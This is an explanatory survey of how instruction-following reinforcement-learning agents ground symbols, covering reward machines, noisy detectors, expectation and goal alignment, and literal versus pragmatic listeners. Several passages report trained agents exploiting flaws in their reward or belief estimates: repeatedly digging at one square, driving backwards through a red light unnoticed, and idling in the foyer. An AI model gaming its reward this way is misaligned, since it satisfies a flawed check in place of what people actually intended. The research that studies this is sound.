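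A name therefore comes to mean whatever behaviour earned reward in the tasks that contained it. If "get coffee" had always come before "go to office" in training, the policy for "get coffee" could carry the coffee all the way to the office, leaving the "go to office" policy with nothing to do, and the reward would be the same. If a person later asked only for "get coffee", the agent would still take the coffee to the office. (When an agent develops its own symbols, people don't choose the names either.) Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, note that methods of this kind need no detector for their symbols but handle only simple sequences of subtasks.

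Linear temporal logic can express much more. Its building blocks are propositions, statements that are true or false at each step, such as "coffee" for "the agent is at the coffee machine". The person joins them with "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬), and with operators about time. F means "at this step or some later one", and G means "at this step and every later one". The formula

F(coffee ∧ F office)

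is true of an episode if "coffee" holds at some step and "office" holds at that step or afterwards. Adding "∧ G ¬decoration" forbids the agent ever to step on the decorations. Given a record of which propositions held at each step, a program can check the whole formula mechanically.

This confines any mismatch to the propositions, at least for a person who knows what F and G mean. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at an intersection. A formula can state exactly how the car should behave when the light is red or a pedestrian is crossing, but the car still has to judge from its cameras and laser scanner whether the light is red.

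### Coffee, then the office

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads which symbols are true at each step, updates its state and outputs a reward. People can write one directly or generate one from a formula in a suitable version of temporal logic. A standard example comes from OfficeWorld, a 12-by-9 grid in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. Some squares contain a coffee machine, the mail, the office or decorations that the agent must avoid.

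*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reward machine for the task of going to the coffee machine and then to the office. The reward machine has four states: u₀ (no coffee yet), u₁ (coffee fetched), u_A (task done) and u_R (task failed).

| Current state | Symbols true at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
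| u₀ | coffee, without office or decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee and office together, without decoration | u_A | 1 |
| u₀ | decoration | u_R | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, without decoration | u_A | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | u_R | 0 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The second row covers maps where one square holds both the coffee machine and the office. Going to the office without coffee falls under "anything else", so it neither helps nor harms. In their own experiments, Parac and colleagues give the agent a reward of −1 for reaching u_R.

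Suppose the agent starts on square (4, 6). It moves left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), goes back right to (4, 6), and then moves down twice to the office at (4, 4). The symbols true at these five moments are none, coffee, none, none and office. The reward machine starts in u₀ and stays there after the first reading. It moves to u₁ on "coffee", stays there for two steps, and moves to u_A on "office", which gives the reward of 1.

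The agent stands on (4, 6) twice in this episode and should go left the first time and down the second. A policy that took only the square as input would give the same action probabilities both times, so the policy also takes the machine's state as input and is written π(a|s, u). A reward is non-Markovian when it depends on the history as well as on the current state and action. Pairing the square with the machine state makes the reward Markovian, so standard learning algorithms apply.

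The machine also speeds up learning, because it shows how the task divides into parts. The training program can give a small extra reward when the machine gets closer to u_A. It can also reuse a single recorded move for several machine states, for example by calculating the reward for the same move if the agent had already fetched the coffee.

### Where the meaning sits

The labelling function L(s, a, s′), not the table, determines what counts as coffee. It takes the state before a move, the action and the state after it, and returns the set of symbols that are true. In OfficeWorld, L((4, 6), left, (3, 6)) = {coffee}. The agent's grounding A("coffee") is therefore the set of moves for which L returns a set containing "coffee".

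If a programmer attached the label "coffee" to the square with a tea machine, the table would stay the same. The agent would learn to visit the tea machine and then the office, and would collect full reward. Even the correct label means less than the everyday word, because "coffee" becomes true as soon as the agent stands on the right square, with no cup involved.

The table also shows the harm a wrong label can do. If the detector wrongly reports coffee while the machine is in u₀, the machine moves to u₁, and no row returns it to u₀. The agent then goes to the office without coffee. A missed detection does less harm, since the machine stays in u₀ and the agent can try again.

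### A 1 per cent error rate

Suppose a detector falsely reports coffee on 1 per cent of steps, and that each step's error is independent of the others. The chance of getting through 100 steps without a false report is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Over 500 steps, the longest episode that Parac and colleagues allow for this task, it is more than 99 per cent. To get the 100-step figure down to 5 per cent, the detector could make a false report on only about one step in 2,000. (A false report is harmless if the agent already has its coffee.)

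A single report from a highly accurate detector can also be less trustworthy than it looks. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the map has 108 squares and two coffee machines, and the detector is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not coffee is present. An agent that visited every square once could expect 1.98 correct reports of coffee and 1.06 false ones, so when the detector reports coffee, the chance that it is there is only 65 per cent.

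Real errors are rarely independent, and this can change the 63 per cent figure in either direction. If bad lighting makes the detector report coffee throughout one episode in a hundred, the average error rate is still 1 per cent, but the other 99 episodes have no false reports. If instead the detector is always wrong about one of the 108 squares, a wandering agent may seldom step there. But if that square is closer than the real coffee machine, an agent rewarded by this detector will learn to go there, as with the orange ball, and nearly every episode will fail.

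The wrongly labelled square is a steady difference in meaning, since A("coffee") includes a square that H("coffee") does not. With random detection error, the person and the agent's designers agree about what the symbol should pick out, but the detector sometimes misses it. Taking a second reading helps with random error, because the new reading will probably be right, but it doesn't help with a steady difference, because the second reading will match the first. Formal results on people and agents with differing models address steady differences, but most of the experiments on reward machines concern detection error.

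### Acting without knowing the machine's state

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats unreliable symbols as a problem of partial observability. The agent can see all or part of the environment's state s, but it cannot see the reward machine's state u, because u depends on the true labels. It therefore has to estimate its progress through the task and act on that estimate. If it estimates a 65 per cent chance that it has coffee, a second trip to another coffee machine may be worth the time.

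The 2024 paper by Li and colleagues proves that this problem is equivalent to a standard partially observable decision problem. It also proves that improving the agent's detector does not change which behaviour is best, because the detector works only from what the agent has already observed and so adds no information. A better detector does make the best behaviour easier to learn. Access to the true labels can change which behaviour is best, but only when part of the environment is hidden, because the labels may then reveal something the agent could not otherwise know.

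Both papers compare several ways to estimate u. Thresholding, which the 2024 paper calls "Naive", treats each symbol as true if the detector gives it a probability of at least 50 per cent, and then runs the machine as usual. Independent belief updating keeps a probability b(u) for every machine state and revises all of them after each step:

b_new(u) = Σ b_old(u′) · P(σ)

Here σ is a set of symbols that may have been true at this step, P(σ) is the detector's probability for that set, and the sum covers every combination of u′ and σ that takes the machine to u. Li and colleagues favour a method that skips the symbols and trains a network to predict the machine's state from the whole history of the episode. The 2024 version is called temporal dependency modelling (TDM). The papers also include agents with a memory but no reward machine, and agents with access to the ground truth.

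The differences are clearest in a gold-mining grid, where a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It gives one pyrite square a 60 per cent chance of holding gold. A thresholding agent treats this as certain, so it often digs there and goes straight to the depot with nothing of value.

Belief updating goes wrong when the robot digs repeatedly at a square that it gives a 30 per cent chance of holding gold. After one dig, it reasonably estimates a 30 per cent chance that it has gold. After a second dig the formula gives 51 per cent, and after k digs 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 97 per cent for ten. But the square either holds gold or it doesn't, so further digging there should leave the estimate at 30 per cent. The trained agent exploited this mistake by digging in the same place repeatedly. With TDM, which in this small grid counted only the first dig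 at a square, the agent dug at several different squares before going to the depot.

In 2022, Li and colleagues gradually increased the size of the detector's errors in a similar grid. Thresholding worked well while all the errors were small, because rounding removed them, but it failed as soon as an error pushed any square to the wrong side of 50 per cent. Belief updating did poorly overall, mainly because it treated linked readings from repeated digs as independent. A version that accounted for the link was much more robust.

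Thresholding has a second weakness. It discards the detector's uncertainty, which can mislead the agent even when the detector's probabilities are as accurate as possible. In a simulated driving task, the agent must pass a traffic light to collect a package and then return home. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the intersection. If the light is green more often than red, the most likely guess is always that the agent has not run a red light. The thresholding agent therefore never registers a violation when reversing, and it often learned to drive through backwards instead of waiting.

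Belief updating failed in a kitchen-cleaning task. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can't check until it enters the kitchen. After t steps outside, the formula gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ that a given chore is done. This reaches 98 per cent after ten steps, although the correct probability is still one in three. The trained robot often stayed in the foyer, with a high estimated probability that the kitchen was clean.

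The 2024 paper adds a task that resembles the red ball example. A simulated robot car sees three coloured pillars and receives the name of a colour. It has to touch the matching pillar, avoid the others and then enter a portal. The colours come from a set of 18 and change in every episode, so the car has to learn which names go with which mixtures of red, green and blue light. Its detectors were trained on 2,000 correctly labelled recorded episodes, about 3.7 million steps in total.

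On all four tasks, TDM learned about as quickly as an agent that could see the true labels, and it reached similar final scores. Agents with a memory but no machine made little progress on any task. Thresholding and belief updating did well on some tasks and badly on others, depending on whether their simplifications fit the task.

In these experiments, TDM learns from recordings marked with the true machine state, and all the agents receive true rewards during training. The experimenters' labelling function determines what counts as "true", regardless of what a later user means by "blue". The driving and kitchen tasks test how agents handle missing information, and the colour task tests how well a detector learns one fixed set of names.

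The pyrite square is closer to a steady difference, because the robot overrates it in every episode. Digging elsewhere as well protects the robot, but the robot does this only because it is not certain that the pyrite is gold.

Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from OpenAI, as the detector in the driving task, without special training. They showed it pictures of the grid and asked what colour the agent's square was. With thresholding or belief updating, its answers tracked the machine's state nearly as well as those of a detector trained on the task. GPT-4o learned what "red" refers to from its own training data, so this is some evidence that it uses the word as the experimenters do. The test was easy, though, because a traffic light uses typical colours, which models and people tend to name the same way.

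### Learning the machine as well

In all these experiments the agent receives a correct reward machine and is unsure only about the symbols. Prob-IRM, the method in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), is not given a reward machine and has to work out the structure of the task from episodes with unreliable labels.

At the start, the agent has a blank machine that never signals success or failure. As the agent acts, its detectors give a probability for every symbol at every step. At the end of an episode it learns for certain, perhaps from a human supervisor, whether it succeeded, failed or ran out of time. Prob-IRM then generates several possible versions of the episode by randomly setting each symbol to true or false according to the detector's probability. If the detector gave coffee a 90 per cent chance, about nine in ten versions will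 include it.

A logic-based learning program then searches for a machine that is short and consistent with most of these versions. Each extra rule and each version the machine gets wrong adds a penalty. Ignoring a frequent sequence of symbols therefore adds a large penalty, while ignoring a rare one, which is more likely to come from a detector's mistake, adds little. The agent trains with the resulting machine until the machine's predictions of success and failure differ too much from the real outcomes, and the program then searches for a better one.

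The 2024 experiments used OfficeWorld and set the noise level by how often a report of a symbol was correct. When only the first symbol the task required was noisy (or both coffee and mail, where either could come first), Prob-IRM often matched agents that had a correct handwritten machine. It did worse than those agents on the coffee-and-mail task when only half of the reports were correct, and on the longest task, visiting four places in order, at the two highest noise levels. When all the relevant detectors were noisy, the method became very slow if fewer than about 75 per cent of reports were correct, and at 50 per cent the runs did not finish within 24 hours.

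The 2026 version by Parac and colleagues replaces the table of values with a neural network and adds WaterWorld, in which the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a set order. Prob-IRM solved all three WaterWorld tasks when labels were correct 80 or 90 per cent of the time. An earlier method that treated every label as correct did much worse once some labels were wrong. At 80 per cent, Prob-IRM still had trouble with the four-place OfficeWorld task, mainly because of one difficult set of maps.

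Longer instructions are harder to learn because each extra symbol can be detected wrongly. With 80 per cent of reports correct, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did less well with four and much worse with five. If each report is right with probability 0.8 and all of them have to be right, about half of the episodes with three places are free of errors, but only a third of those with five. The learning program then has fewer error-free examples of success.

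On the coffee task, when all three relevant detectors were noisy, agents with learned machines did better than agents with the correct one. The correct machine lets the agent go directly from u₀ to u_A if coffee and office are true together. With noisy detectors, there is a small chance of this at every step, and the chances add up over an episode until the agent wrongly concludes that it has finished. The learned machines accumulated this error more slowly. The people who wrote the correct machine assumed that symbols would be detected reliably, and the best way to write the instruction changed when they weren't.

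Prob-IRM uses independent belief updating, so it has the same problem with repeated readings as the mining robot. In one worked example, the agent pushes against a wall beside the coffee machine and receives the same reading three times. Its estimate of having coffee rises from 65 to 88 and then 96 per cent. Parac and colleagues say such overestimates had little practical effect in their experiments.

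They also compared belief updating with thresholding. When 80 per cent of reports were correct, a threshold of 70 per cent worked well, but one of 90 per cent rejected every report, so the agent learned nothing. A designer who uses thresholding therefore needs to know roughly how reliable the detectors are.

Most of these experiments use artificial detectors that make random mistakes at a set rate. In one comparison, Parac and colleagues replaced them with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 episodes. A fixed classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so its mistakes repeat. The classifiers recognised coffee well, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and false detections, but they were worse at recognising the office (0.72) and the decorations (0.59). Even agents with the correct machine ended up below their best performance, and Prob-IRM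 did slightly worse than they did. This suggests that repeated errors are harder to overcome, but it doesn't prove it, because some of the classifiers were also inaccurate.

A learned machine can also miss part of an instruction when every label is right. Suppose the only route to the office passes the coffee station. Every successful episode includes coffee, so the shortest machine that fits all the episodes requires only reaching the office. The agent succeeds until someone opens a second door, and then it goes straight to the office without coffee, because nothing in its training distinguished "coffee, then office" from "office".

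### Who supplies the labels?

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) learns to ground its symbols from a fixed, labelled dataset, so designers don't have to write a detector for each symbol by hand. As in imitation learning, the agent then uses "coffee" the way whoever labelled the data did. More examples would reduce detection error but would not remove any consistent difference between how the labeller and the user use the word.

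*GRAIL* (2026) warns that an agent learning symbols without labels, from task reward alone, can learn "left" and "right" swapped. Suppose every training instruction tells the agent to visit both the left and right rooms, in either order. The agent earns the same rewards whether its two detectors are correct or swapped, so further training on these instructions cannot show which it has learned. An instruction to visit only the left room would expose a swap, as long as whoever gave the reward used "left" in the ordinary way. An agent with the symbols swapped would consistently use the words differently from people, without making any detection errors. Keeping a belief over machine states would not help, because the agent would be certain each time that it had gone to the correct room.

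## What do these methods assume about shared meaning, and what follows when the assumption is false?

All the main training methods use a program, a set of labels or a model to determine whether behaviour fits an instruction, and they assume that the person who later gives the instruction would judge it the same way. This leaves room for errors such as a robot finishing training with "left" and "right" swapped.

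| Training method | What decides whether behaviour fits the words | What the method assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a programmed check | Code written by the designers | The person uses each word as the code does |
| Imitation learning | Sentences that annotators matched to recordings | The person would describe the recordings as the annotators did |
| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model | A model's score for how well behaviour matches the text | The person would also prefer the behaviour that scores highest |
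| Reinforcement learning with formal symbols | The labelling function | The person would apply each symbol in the same situations |

Researchers who study misunderstandings between people and agents often assume shared meaning too. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, note that most models of their type, including their own, treat groundings as known to both sides. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, make a similar assumption about "fluents", the true-or-false facts that make up a state, and call it common throughout their field. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that even where people and machines seem to share a concept, such as whether a text is positive or negative, careful inspection would show a difference. The paper predicts this difference but does not measure it, and the results on colour names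 suggest that it is small for typical cases and larger for borderline ones.

### Why training does not expose a mismatch

Suppose the playroom robot, whose "red" also covers orange, succeeds in 95 per cent of its attempts by its own check. Half of the rooms contain an orange ball as well as the red one, and in those rooms the robot picks either ball equally often. The person agrees with the check in every room without an orange ball, but accepts only half of the deliveries that the check counts as successes in the other rooms. The success rate that the person sees is therefore

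0.95 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.71

The missing 24 percentage points are orange balls that the robot delivered and its check counted as red.

More training hardly helps. If the robot improves to 99 per cent success by its own check, it succeeds 74 per cent of the time by the person's standard, and even a robot that always passes its own check reaches only 75 per cent. Both balls earn the same reward, so training does not favour the red one. Testing the robot in new rooms will not reveal the problem either if the same check is used to score it.

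The size of the gap depends on how often a room has an orange ball. If only one room in 50 has one, the person sees a success rate of 94 per cent and may never notice a problem. If the robot then moves to a house where an orange ball is always present, its success rate falls below 50 per cent, although the robot has not changed.

Someone watching the robot can notice the mismatch quickly if the confusing object is common. In the original example, the chance that the robot never delivers an orange ball in ten attempts is about 7 per cent. If only one room in 50 contains an orange ball, that chance rises to about 91 per cent, so a short trial would probably miss the problem.

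Noticing a failure is also easier than finding its cause. Subramonyam and colleagues describe a user who finds a poster "too childish". The cause could be the colours, the lettering, the pictures, the amount of text or the system's assumptions about the audience. Asking for a "less childish" poster may fix one of these, miss the real problem or spoil something the user liked.

### The two switches

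In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) formalise how a person can give an agent a reward function that looks right but produces the wrong behaviour. Their account has three parts. The human model contains the person's beliefs about what the agent can do and what each action leads to. The robot model contains the actions the agent can actually take and their actual effects. The expectation set lists what the person wants to happen, as conditions on how often the agent visits certain states.

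Each condition names a set of states and uses a comparison such as "=" or ">" to relate their occupancy frequency to a number between 0 and 1. Occupancy frequency is roughly the share of its time that the agent spends in those states, with later steps counting for less. "Never enter the unsafe state" becomes a frequency equal to 0, and "reach the goal" becomes one greater than 0. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that lists of these conditions can represent what people expect, not that people think in such lists.

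A person accepts a reward function if, according to the human model, every policy they think the agent might choose would meet all the expectations. The reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot model breaks an expectation. The main theorem is that in some cases every reward function the person would accept is misspecified.

One example is enough for the proof. An agent can press switch A, which leads to an unsafe state, or switch B, which leads to a safe one, and can do nothing after that. The person wants the safe state but wrongly believes that A leads there. The person can only choose how much reward to give for each press.

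| Reward for pressing | What the person expects | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| More for A than for B | It presses A and ends up safe | It presses A and ends up unsafe |
| More for B than for A | It presses B and ends up unsafe, so the person rejects this reward | It presses B and ends up safe |
| The same for both | It may press either | It may press either, and A leads to the unsafe state |

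No row contains a reward function that both passes the person's test and works in the real world. The reward function in the second row works, but the person would never choose it. The theorem is therefore narrower than the claim that no reward function can produce the right behaviour.

The example also depends on rewarding the presses. If the person could reward the safe state instead, a single reward function would work in both models. The person would expect the agent to press A, but the agent would use its own correct knowledge to press B and end up safe. Rewarding results instead of actions therefore protects against false beliefs about the agent, but only if both sides recognise the same result. If the agent's detector labels the unsafe state "safe", a reward for "safe" again leads the agent to the unsafe state.

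Mechergui and Sreedharan use the theorem to criticise inverse reward design, which treats the reward function a person wrote as evidence about one true reward function. In the switch example, no single reward function suits both the world the person imagines and the real one. The person's expectations do apply in both, so Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the agent infer them, then either satisfy them in its own model or recognise that it can't.

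### Working back to what the person expected

The algorithm handles a simple type of expectation, in which the person wants the robot to visit some states and never enter others. It assumes the robot knows the human model, and uses that model and the reward function the person wrote to work out which policies would be optimal if the person's beliefs were true.

The person would have rejected the reward function if any of those policies entered a forbidden state, so the algorithm treats every state that none of them enters as possibly forbidden. Every policy must also visit any state that the person wants the robot to visit, so the algorithm treats every state that all of them visit as a possible goal. Both lists usually contain states that the person doesn't care about.

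Reading the lists directly from the rewards would be simpler but less reliable, because people often reward steps they think will help the robot, even when those steps don't matter in themselves. They also leave out states they think the robot is bound to reach or could never reach.

Next, the robot searches its own model for a policy that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If it finds one, it can act without asking anything. Otherwise, it finds the policy that breaks these conditions as little as possible and asks about a state where they conflict, for example "do I need to avoid this state?" It repeats the search after each answer until it finds a suitable policy, establishes that none exists or runs out of states to ask about.

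Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five types of grid world with up to 144 squares, where the simulated person was wrong about something, such as the position of an obstacle or the existence of a moving walkway. The algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, with the highest average on a grid with 121 squares. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which cannot ask questions, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. An earlier method that does ask questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

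The new algorithm broke no expectations because it is designed to return only policies that meet every condition still on its lists. This guarantee holds if the human model is correct and the answers are true. No people took part in the tests, and a program looked up the answers in each task's definition. The experiments therefore show that the search is practical on small problems, but they did not test whether people could understand and answer the questions.

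*Goal Alignment* applies the same idea to goals. In its example, someone asks a robot for a cup of tea and hopes for good leaves, but the robot's shortest plan uses the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The person also explains how to do the job: fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The person doesn't know that the robot can't climb.

The robot can still learn from this plan. It simulates the plan in the human model and lists the facts that would be true at the end, including that the tea is made, it contains good leaves and the robot used a ladder. The real goal must include what the person asked for and can't include anything missing from this list. The robot first looks for a plan of its own that makes everything on the list true. It can't use a ladder, so it asks whether the ladder matters. When the person says that it doesn't, the robot can get the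 good leaves another way.

Asking "Are you sure you only need tea?" is unlikely to help, because the person overlooked the quality of the leaves for the same reason they would never think to mention water. They could much more easily answer a question that names a requirement, such as "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that people can recognise a requirement when somebody names it, even if they couldn't have listed it themselves.

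They ran the method on 25 standard planning problems, hiding one part of the goal and giving the simulated person false beliefs about the robot's actions. In 13 problems, the robot could achieve everything on the list and asked no questions. The reduction in questions varied across the other 12. A planetary rover problem took an average of 29 questions out of a possible 55, while a block-stacking problem took 6.4 out of 7.

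Both methods assume that the person's beliefs are known, which is a strong assumption. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, relax it by giving the robot a set of possible models of what the person believes. In their example, a tourist who has never heard of the city's metro asks for a route to the art museum. The tourist expects and wants to cross the river and walk through the centre, but doesn't mention this because every route they know goes that way. A metro route would reach the museum but skip both.

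The method looks for bottlenecks, which are states that every possible route to the goal passes through. The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the possible human models, tries to plan a route that includes them, and asks about any it can't fit in. There may be infinitely many possible human models, but bottlenecks depend only on which moves are possible, not on how likely each result is. If the number of states is finite, the robot therefore has only a finite number of cases to examine.

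### False beliefs and different words

In all three papers, the person has false beliefs about what the agent can do or how its world works, but the person and the agent describe that world in the same terms. *Goal Alignment* lists vocabulary, knowledge of the task and reasoning ability as separate ways in which people and agents can differ, but then assumes that they share a vocabulary.

The theorem about reward functions has a close counterpart for words. Suppose a person wants the red ball, but the playroom robot has the meanings of "red" and "orange" swapped. The two words then behave like the two switches. "Bring the red ball" seems right to the person but gets the orange ball. "Bring the orange ball" would get the red one, but the person would reject it as wrong. Every instruction the person would accept fails, at least until they discover the swap.

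The remedy works less well here, because the robot has to put its questions into words. If the robot that counts orange as red asks "Does the ball have to be red?", the person will truthfully say yes, and the robot will keep holding the orange ball. The robot would do better to hold up the ball and ask "Is this the one?"

An answer that sounds like confirmation can hide an error. In a game described in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), a vision-language model had to describe baskets so that a human partner could place them in the right positions. In one round, the model described the wrong basket and asked the partner to confirm when it was in place. The partner replied "done". In the next round, the model described a basket that the partner had already placed. When the partner pointed this out, the model replied "got it" and treated the basket as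 correct. The model had chosen the wrong basket, not used a word differently from its partner, but a robot that checks its goals by asking could also be misled by an answer that sounds like confirmation.

*Expectation Alignment* allows one kind of difference in concepts. Its framework still applies if each state in the robot's model corresponds to exactly one state in the person's, so the robot may draw distinctions that the person ignores. It does not cover the reverse case. If the robot's state records "reddish ball" for two colours the person distinguishes, one robot state corresponds to two of the person's states, and the robot can't tell whether it has met the person's expectation, however many questions it asks about its own states.

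### Mistaking a belief for a preference

Rane and colleagues study a related problem for agents that learn by watching people. The person being watched may have a simplified picture of the task, called a construal. People simplify because their attention is limited, and they may leave out something important. Someone standing in a bike lane has probably not noticed it, but an observer who assumes they have might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

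In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the observer assumes that the person knows how the world works and estimates P(R | ζ) to find the reward function R that best explains the person's recorded path ζ. Rane and colleagues instead have the observer estimate P(R, T̃ | ζ), where T̃ is the person's belief about where each action leads. The observer then considers explanations that combine a preference with a belief.

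Their main example is Alice, who wants a coffee. She prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant.

An example with invented numbers shows how this misleads an observer. Suppose the observer sees Alice make three trips. On the first, the bakery and the restaurant are both easy to reach, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is behind an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that 90 per cent of the time she picks her favourite of the places she thinks she can reach, and that the observer starts with no view about which she prefers.

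An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the unlocked buildings compares 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 for the bakery with 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for the restaurant, and concludes with 90 per cent confidence that she prefers the restaurant. A second observer gives equal weight to the possibility that she doesn't know. If she doesn't, she thought she had only one choice on the last two trips, so they aren't evidence about her taste. The total for the bakery rises to 0.009 + 0.9 = 0.909 and the total for the restaurant to 0.081 + 0.1 = 0.181, so this observer thinks it 83 per cent likely that she prefers the bakery.

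Rane and colleagues built this situation into three small mazes. Dark squares were walls, and lighter squares called notches were gaps a walker could pass through. One simulated walker preferred a pink goal but treated the notches as walls, so it reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard method confidently but wrongly inferred that this walker preferred the yellow goal. The method that also accounted for the walker's beliefs correctly inferred a preference for pink, and it did about as well as the standard method when the walker understood notches.

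They also derive a limit on how much the mistake can cost. The difference in total reward between an agent that accounts for the person's picture of the task and one that doesn't is at most

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · d

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size and d measures the largest difference between the real effects of an action and the effects the person imagines. The limit grows quickly as γ approaches 1. For γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, it is 90 × d. But no two policies can differ by more than 20 in total reward under those settings, and d is 2 when a person takes a gap for a wall. The limit is then 180, so it tells us nothing about the maze. It is more informative when the person's beliefs are only slightly wrong.

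A study with 100 people tested whether humans make the same allowance for beliefs. Participants watched replays of the walkers' paths, then judged whether each walker realised that notches were passable and which goal the walker preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98 or 99 per cent identified the preferred goal. In the hard scenario, where the walker liked pink but didn't realise that notches were passable, 70 per cent did.

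People's answers correlated more closely with the method that considers beliefs (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), though each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might overlook the notches and so think a goal was out of reach. The study therefore shows that most people can allow for someone else's concepts when prompted, though three in ten still got the hard case wrong.

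This work is closer to vocabulary mismatch than the switch example, because the walker has no distinction between notches and walls. An instruction can reflect the same kind of gap. Alice may tell a robot to "go round the buildings" only because she thinks they are all locked. A robot that takes this as a dislike of buildings will always avoid the unlocked ones too, but one that knows what she believes could offer her a short cut through them.

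### Should an agent read beyond the literal words?

An agent could try to make up for such gaps by considering why the person chose a particular instruction or demonstration. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, show that this can backfire for robots that learn from demonstrations instead of words. A literal person does the task well, while a pedagogic person does it in a way that teaches the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

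In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show this. Suppose the robot starts with no opinion and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal now thinks it two-thirds likely that the grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain of it, because a pedagogic person would have taken the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal, the second robot is certain of something that may be false.

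Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for any task in which person and robot share the same payoff. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot, and U for the payoff. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person would. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. So when the robot is wrong about the person, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

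The ranking guarantees that the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's, but not that its average is better. If the four payoffs were 10, 2, 1 and 0.9, and half of all people were pedagogic, the pedagogic robot would average 5.45 and the literal robot 1.5. A designer who expects many users to teach deliberately could reasonably choose the pedagogic robot.

Data from real people favoured the literal robot more strongly than the proof does. Milli and Dragan used paths that 60 people had drawn through grids of tiles in three colours, where each colour could be safe or deduct points. Some participants knew that a learner would study their path and that the learner's score would earn them a bonus. The robots had to infer from the paths which colours were safe. The pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the proof predicts. It did slightly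 worse than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that people taught in different ways. Only 70 per cent of those asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, this mixture cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal robot's. That effect was too small to explain the whole result. Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's paths more accurately didn't help either, since a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for working out the goal behind it.

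Sumers and colleagues reached a more favourable result with language. In their game, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's value depends on its colour and pattern, and only the guide knows the values. The guide can give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that blue is worth −2. An instruction helps only when that mushroom is available, while the tourist can use what a description reveals about value in any patch.

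The better choice depends on how long the tourist will act alone. If the tourist will make H choices after hearing the advice, its worth to the guide is

(1/H) × (value in the present patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average value in future patches)

With H = 1, only the present patch counts, and nothing works better than an instruction that names the best mushroom. With H = 4, future patches make up three-quarters of the total, and a description is usually better. The same reasoning would apply to a household robot. "Bring me that cup" suits a single errand, while "I don't like plastic cups" is more useful to a robot that will lay the table every day.

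Ninety-nine people played the guide and gave 2,772 pieces of advice, chosen from menus. They mostly chose instructions for tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions for those who would visit more, as the model predicts. Sumers and colleagues then compared simulated listeners by the average value of the mushrooms they would pick in future patches. A literal listener scored 0.79. A pragmatic listener, which infers what values would have led the guide to choose the advice, scored 0.94 when it also had to infer how far ahead the guide was thinking. Pragmatic listeners that always assumed one patch scored 0.83, and those that always assumed four scored 0.91. Most of the gain came from instructions, because the literal listener learns only which mushroom to take, while the pragmatic one also infers something about the values behind the advice.

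Here, unlike in the study of demonstrations, reading beyond the literal words therefore helped even when the listener was partly wrong about the speaker. People's choices from menus were probably easier to model than their free movement through a grid. The pragmatic listeners' results may also be slightly inflated, because Sumers and colleagues tuned one parameter, how reliably the guide picks the best advice, on the same data.

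Neither study tested what happens when the person and the agent use words differently. Taking instructions literally doesn't prevent misunderstanding in that case, because the agent still relies on its own definitions. A pragmatic agent may make the error worse by drawing further conclusions from a word it has misread.

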